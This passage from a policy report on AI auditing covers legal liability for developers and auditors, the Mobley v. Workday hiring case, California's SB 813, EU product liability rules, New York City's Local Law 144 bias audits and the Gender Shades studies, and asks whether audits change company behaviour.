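| Share of failures the check catches | Expected harm avoided per use | Was it negligent to decline the check? | Would it probably have prevented this injury? |
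|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | No | No |
| 30% | $15 | Yes | No |
| 80% | $40 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the developer was negligent but the patient may still lose, because the check would have had only a 30% chance of catching this failure. Every patient would face the same problem, so the developer might never pay damages for omitting a precaution it should have taken. Better records can solve this. If the auditor found that the check catches nearly all tenfold dosing errors but few others, and the logs show a tenfold error, this patient has a strong case.

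The patient whose hospital was attacked by criminals using a frontier model would have more trouble in court. An audit might show that the developer knew its safeguards against hacking were weak. But the developer could argue that the criminals are to blame for the attack and would otherwise have used another company's model.

### Discrimination and false statements

In an American discrimination case based on unequal outcomes, a bias audit can establish the disparity and also help show that the employer could have reduced it. Even if the employer proves that its hiring tool is job-related, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that worked as well and caused less disparity. If an auditor reported that ignoring career breaks would reduce the disparity and leave the tool just as good at predicting job performance, an employer that kept penalising applicants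 for them would be in a weak position.

Applicants may have to bring these cases themselves, because an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such claims low priority (Chang, 2026). The order can't repeal the statute that lets private applicants sue.

An audit can also help prove that a public statement was false. Suppose a developer announces in May that it tests every model for biological risks before release, although its auditor reported in April that it had skipped one model. Investors suing for securities fraud have to show that the company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about it, and caused them a loss. The April report would help them show that the statement was false and that the developer knew it. It would help much less against a statement like "we take safety seriously", which courts usually consider too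 vague for anyone to rely on.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over a hiring tool shows how hard it is to get this kind of evidence. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court let the case go ahead because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, which would make Workday their "agent".

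In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday asked the court to reject these classes and break up the age group. A hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

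Much of the argument is about causation. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The case concerns three features built by two companies, and each employer can switch them on and configure them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

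Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to one of 112 employers that had turned on one of the features or to one of nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections, whatever the software did. An auditor with the employers' records could run a better test by comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer.

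The plaintiffs have struggled to get those records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The court found that Workday lacked the necessary control over the data because its contract says the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. A law could prevent this by requiring either the vendor or the customer to keep the records and produce them on request.

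### Privilege and the fear of creating evidence

The same ruling let Workday withhold its own bias tests from the plaintiffs under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, give three reasons why the privilege covered the test data: Workday said that its lawyers had curated the data, that the tests were meant to provide legal advice rather than serve a business purpose, and that it had not given the data to a regulator.

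Workday mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The plaintiffs argued that this gave up the privilege, but the court held that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed was not enough. A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so those reports might show what it knew about possible disparities.

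Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have counsel direct their bias testing. This may encourage companies to test, but it protects careless companies as well as careful ones, and applicants can't tell which they are dealing with.

Privilege is less likely to cover an audit that a statute requires. The Illinois law on frontier developers requires a company to publish a redacted version of its audit report, so the company can hardly claim that the whole audit was confidential legal advice. The law firm Cooley warns that such reports could become evidence in lawsuits and "roadmaps for regulators", and advises developers to review the role of privilege in their audits.

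The fear of creating evidence is most reasonable for companies that can't fix everything. If an auditor reports 200 problems, a developer fixes the 190 that look most serious, and one of the other ten injures someone, the jury will see a written warning that the developer did not act on. The developer's best protection is a record, made at the time, of why it ranked that problem low. A company that avoids audits can still be negligent for failing to discover a danger that a reasonable company would have found.

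### Should passing an audit protect a company?

A company that passes an audit will want to use it in court. When California's SB 813, the law on expert auditors, began in 2025, the main dispute was over how much passing should help. The March 2025 version would have made certification by a state-approved private body a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. After objections, the bill's author agreed to replace this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care.

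The presumption was far weaker. Under the wording in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove a lack of care, so the presumption would have made little difference to anyone with good evidence. It might have helped developers get rid of weak cases early.

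Supporters of legal protection see it as a reward for extra care. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certified companies would meet a higher standard than the rest of the industry, which would reduce overall risk. Dean Ball, who helped develop the idea, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government regulator would be slow to adopt new technology, short of money and exposed to lobbying, and that competing private bodies would cope better. Developers need a reason to join such a scheme if it is voluntary, and protection from lawsuits is a strong one.

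The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the original defence because it would have removed much of the reason to be careful after certification. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the defence, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The Hand example shows the same problem: a developer that has to pay for injuries has good reason to spend $10 per use to avoid $50 of harm, but one with immunity saves nothing by doing so.

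Like other auditors, certifiers would also have had a reason to please their clients, and Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that protection was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed good safety standards. This seems right, since following good standards gives a company a strong defence without any special rule, and following poor ones shouldn't.

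The enacted law does much less. Under section 8898.4, which GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that a company had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations much the same way. The clause covers only whether an audit took place, not its result, so a court will still have to read the findings. A company that relies on its audit in court will find it hard to keep the report privileged.

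The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Workday, opposed even this. In a letter of 25 August, it complained that the bill did not explain who would identify the standards or how a court should decide whether one applied. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively and that voluntary audits would then become expected. The alliance wanted a rule that neither the lack of an audit nor the failure to follow a standard could by itself establish negligence. The law includes only part of this. It creates no liability "solely" for failing to follow a standard, but it doesn't stop a claimant from pointing out that a company had no audit.

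The complaint that the standards are undefined is fair, and the state has until 2028 to address it. The objection that companies would be pressured to get audits is weaker, because a court may reasonably ask why a company didn't check a dangerous product.

Brundage and colleagues discuss a different protection for companies that find a violation through regular audits, disclose it promptly and fix it. The company could get reduced penalties or, under some conditions, immunity, but not in certain serious cases or if it acted in bad faith. This encourages companies to look for problems, whereas protecting any company that passes an audit encourages them to choose auditors who won't find any. If legislators limit the protection to government penalties, victims can still sue.

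### The EU's product liability rules

In the European Union, an injured person may not need to prove negligence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it expressly counts software as a product. It will apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

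Courts in many European countries give claimants much less access to the other side's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an audit report. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

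- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

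An audit could help the patient with the medical chatbot by finding that the chatbot broke a safety requirement of the AI Act, which could trigger the presumption of a defect. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence fails if an auditor did discover it. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control.

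A high failure rate may be enough to show that a product is defective. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a group of devices fails much more often than normal, a court can treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Patients can expect an unusually high level of safety from an implant, so judges might not extend the rule to an ordinary chatbot.

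The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover lost job opportunities, so applicants whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly can't use it. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped them more by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once they establish facts that suggest discrimination. They may have trouble establishing those facts without an audit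 or the employer's records.

### When the auditor is liable

A careless auditor can be liable to its client. Other people who relied on the audit report find it harder to win damages, especially if they only lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an audit firm had negligently approved. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, because otherwise a single mistake could expose auditors to claims of any size from an unlimited number of people. The lender could still sue for fraud.

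California's Supreme Court took a slightly broader view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) and let people sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor specifically meant to influence them. If an AI auditor writes a report for a vendor to show to one large employer, that employer might have a claim, but a customer who finds a summary on the vendor's website probably would not.

Courts are more willing to hold a certifier responsible for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher because the publisher had encouraged shoppers to trust the seal. An auditor that lets a developer advertise a model as "certified safe" could face a similar claim from an injured user. The auditor would be at less risk if its report stated exactly what it had tested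 and how much assurance it offered.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups want auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). That would encourage auditors to be careful, but full liability could drive them out of frontier work. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million for an audit and faces a 1 in 500 chance of having to pay $1 billion. Its expected loss is $2 million, twice its fee. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make licensed verifiers immune in nearly all cases. Capping damages for negligence, but not for fraud or recklessness, would still give auditors some reason to be careful without making the work uninsurable.

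## Do audits change what companies do?

The evidence on whether audits change companies' behaviour is limited and mixed. New York City's law on hiring tools has produced few published audits and no clear sign of fairer hiring. But when two researchers audited face-analysis software in 2018 without the companies' permission, all three companies they named improved their products within months.

### What New York City requires

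The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to help decide who gets hired or promoted must:

- have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell applicants that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses

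The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), industry lobbying helped keep other characteristics, such as age and disability, out of the law.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

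### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

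These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because a missing audit might also mean that the employer has no tool or an exempt one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law applies only if the tool's output is the employer's sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgment, so one employer may need an audit for a tool that another can use slightly differently without one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

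The students would have missed any notice that an employer sends only after someone applies. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

In a much longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits published by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

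Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be fair, or employers may be withholding bad results. Some auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Suppose 60 of 100 audited tools pass. If employers post half of the passing audits and one in twenty of the failing ones, 30 of the 32 audits the public sees (94%) will be passes.

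Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 100 applicants don't state their sex. If half are women, and the tool selects 15 of them and 25 of the men, the true ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools with good published ratios could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

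### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

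The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies, which had found one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The department's review could not have caught an employer that never had an audit, because all 32 companies came from published research on employers that had posted audits.

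The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and whose hotline misdirects most of them will not see much evidence. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about, to study why so few people complain, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

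The department has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner and now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

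Connecticut has copied parts of New York's approach but doesn't require audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell people about automated tools that substantially influence employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that courts may still consider evidence of testing for bias.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

An employer in New York has little to gain from posting an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. If the employer has a 1% chance of having to pay that, its expected cost is about $5,500. A bad audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more. Employers don't have to submit the audit to the city, so officials don't notice when one is missing.

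Local Law 144 does not penalize employers for a poor audit result. This should make them more willing to publish their results, but the risk of being sued under other laws removes much of that willingness.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. This helps applicants only if the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software. Nobody can check this, because the law doesn't require employers to publish figures on human recruiters.

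Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio and a public repository for the audits. The city should widen the coverage first. If it set a minimum ratio but still let employers decide whether the law applied, those whose tools had the lowest ratios would have even more reason to declare themselves exempt.

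### Bias that disappears in the average

A published audit can also miss discrimination in particular jobs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on 4.2 million applications that the vendor Pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto or edit their findings.

Across all the applications, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics had reached a similar conclusion in its own research. The new study also examined each position separately because, under American guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough black applicants to test, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, even after a correction for the number of tests. About 26% of applications from black applicants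 went to positions with an adverse impact on them.

A simple case with two jobs shows how the average can hide this:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black applicants' impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 55 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 1 |
| Both jobs | 115 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.91 |

If a hiring tool disadvantages black applicants for job A but favors them for job B, its combined results can look fair, which doesn't help a black applicant who wants job A. New York lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data for an audit, so the published ratios may hide similar gaps at individual employers.

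Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit in 2021 that Pymetrics had paid for. They inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact. Both studies can be right, since a model may satisfy a constraint in training and still treat real applicants unequally. But a customer who had read only the earlier audit would probably have been too confident. The 2026 study is limited because only 40% of the applicants stated their race. Its data also end before the city began enforcing Local Law 144, so they can't show whether the law improved these tools.

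### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin tone. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, and none had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

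In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), reported these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
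| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. This is good evidence that publicly naming a company can prompt it to improve its product. But the first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so the comparison can't rule out that they were improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and a product that does well on official portraits may do much worse on blurry security footage.

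In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft temporarily ruled out police use of theirs. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex. The audit gave critics of the technology some of their best evidence, but the protests make it hard to tell how much the audit contributed. The publicity also did little to change some companies that used facial recognition. Rite Aid, for example, was still using its untested system on shoppers in 2020.

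### Which audits led to change

*The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. It concluded that only some audits led to the results the auditors wanted.

Journalists had the most effect. ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, helped lead to a settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Their work also helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to disabled people's benefits in Idaho. Academic audits more often ended with a publication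 and no demand for change, although Gender Shades was an exception.

According to Birhane and colleagues, audits had more effect when they named a target and made specific demands. An audit's goals, scope and publicity mattered more than whether it took place before or after a product's release.

The review is a collection of cases, so it can't separate the effect of an audit from other influences. It examined two of the most prominent newsrooms, and journalists tend to pick subjects that will cause an outcry. It also counts investigations by Britain's data protection regulator as audits, including one that led to a £12.7 million fine for TikTok for misusing children's data. Kun cites the fine as an example of how audits outside universities often lead to sanctions and change, but the regulator could impose it because it had legal powers that most auditors lack.

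The large studies of hiring tools published since then have measured the quality of the audits and the bias in the tools, but they provide little evidence on whether companies fixed anything. The evidence on fixes is somewhat better under the EU's Digital Services Act, because auditors check compliance with the same duties every year, but the results have been mixed.

### Audit-washing

"Audit-washing" means using a weak audit to make a harmful system look respectable. The clearest example in Birhane and colleagues' review is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and chose what the audit would cover. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand. HireVue did stop using facial analysis, but only after a campaign group complained to the Federal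 Trade Commission.

Local Law 144 has created a similar risk on a larger scale. The law requires companies only to publish some ratios and sets no minimum for them. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when it took effect, some news outlets reported that companies now had to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". An applicant who sees "independent bias audit" on an employer's website could easily get the wrong impression.

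Defenders of weak audits reply that legislators can tighten them later. The Gujarat experiment with pollution audits supports this, because reforms to a weak audit system there led auditors to report much more honestly. Even New York's weak audits have been useful, because they gave researchers evidence of what was wrong with the law. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, and want audits to follow a standard format and be kept in a permanent public archive.

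Legislators may never tighten a weak audit requirement, and companies that benefit from it will lobby against any change. Connecticut could learn from New York City's experience and chose not to require audits. A weak audit does the most damage if it replaces a stronger check or protects a company from lawsuits. New York City's Local Law 144 does neither, because discrimination law still applies, so the city probably loses little by keeping the law while trying to improve it.

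### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Publicity | Who could impose a penalty? | Who chose the target? | Repetition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Patchy | The city, but not for a poor result | In practice, the employer | Yearly | Few published audits; effect on hiring unknown |
| Gender Shades | Strong | Nobody | Outside researchers | One follow-up | Large improvements at all three named companies |
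| HireVue's audit | Mostly on HireVue's terms | Nobody, until the complaint to the FTC | HireVue | One-off | Change only after the complaint |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Reports went to the regulator | The regulator | The law | Yearly, with rechecks | Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
| Digital Services Act | Published reports | The European Commission | The law | Yearly | Some duties improved and others got worse |

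Whether an audit changes what a company does seems to depend most on whether someone outside the company chooses the target. IBM could not opt out of Gender Shades, and a polluting plant in Gujarat could not declare itself exempt, but employers in New York can come very close to exempting themselves.

Publicity and penalties can partly replace each other. Gender Shades changed what companies did without any threat of a fine, probably because the companies were well known and the finding was easy to understand. An impact ratio for an obscure ranking tool will rarely make the news, so audits of hiring tools depend more on someone who can impose a penalty.

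Repeating audits did little by itself in New York, where the law requires one every year. But repeat audits are needed to find out whether a company has fixed a problem. Without the second test in 2018, the public would have had only the companies' word that their products had improved.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the cases differ in many other ways, and only the Gujarat researchers chose at random who got the stricter audits. A city could get much better evidence if it phased in an audit law, starting with half the employers, chosen by lottery. Every employer would have to keep records of its applicants from the beginning, so that researchers could compare the two halves a year later.
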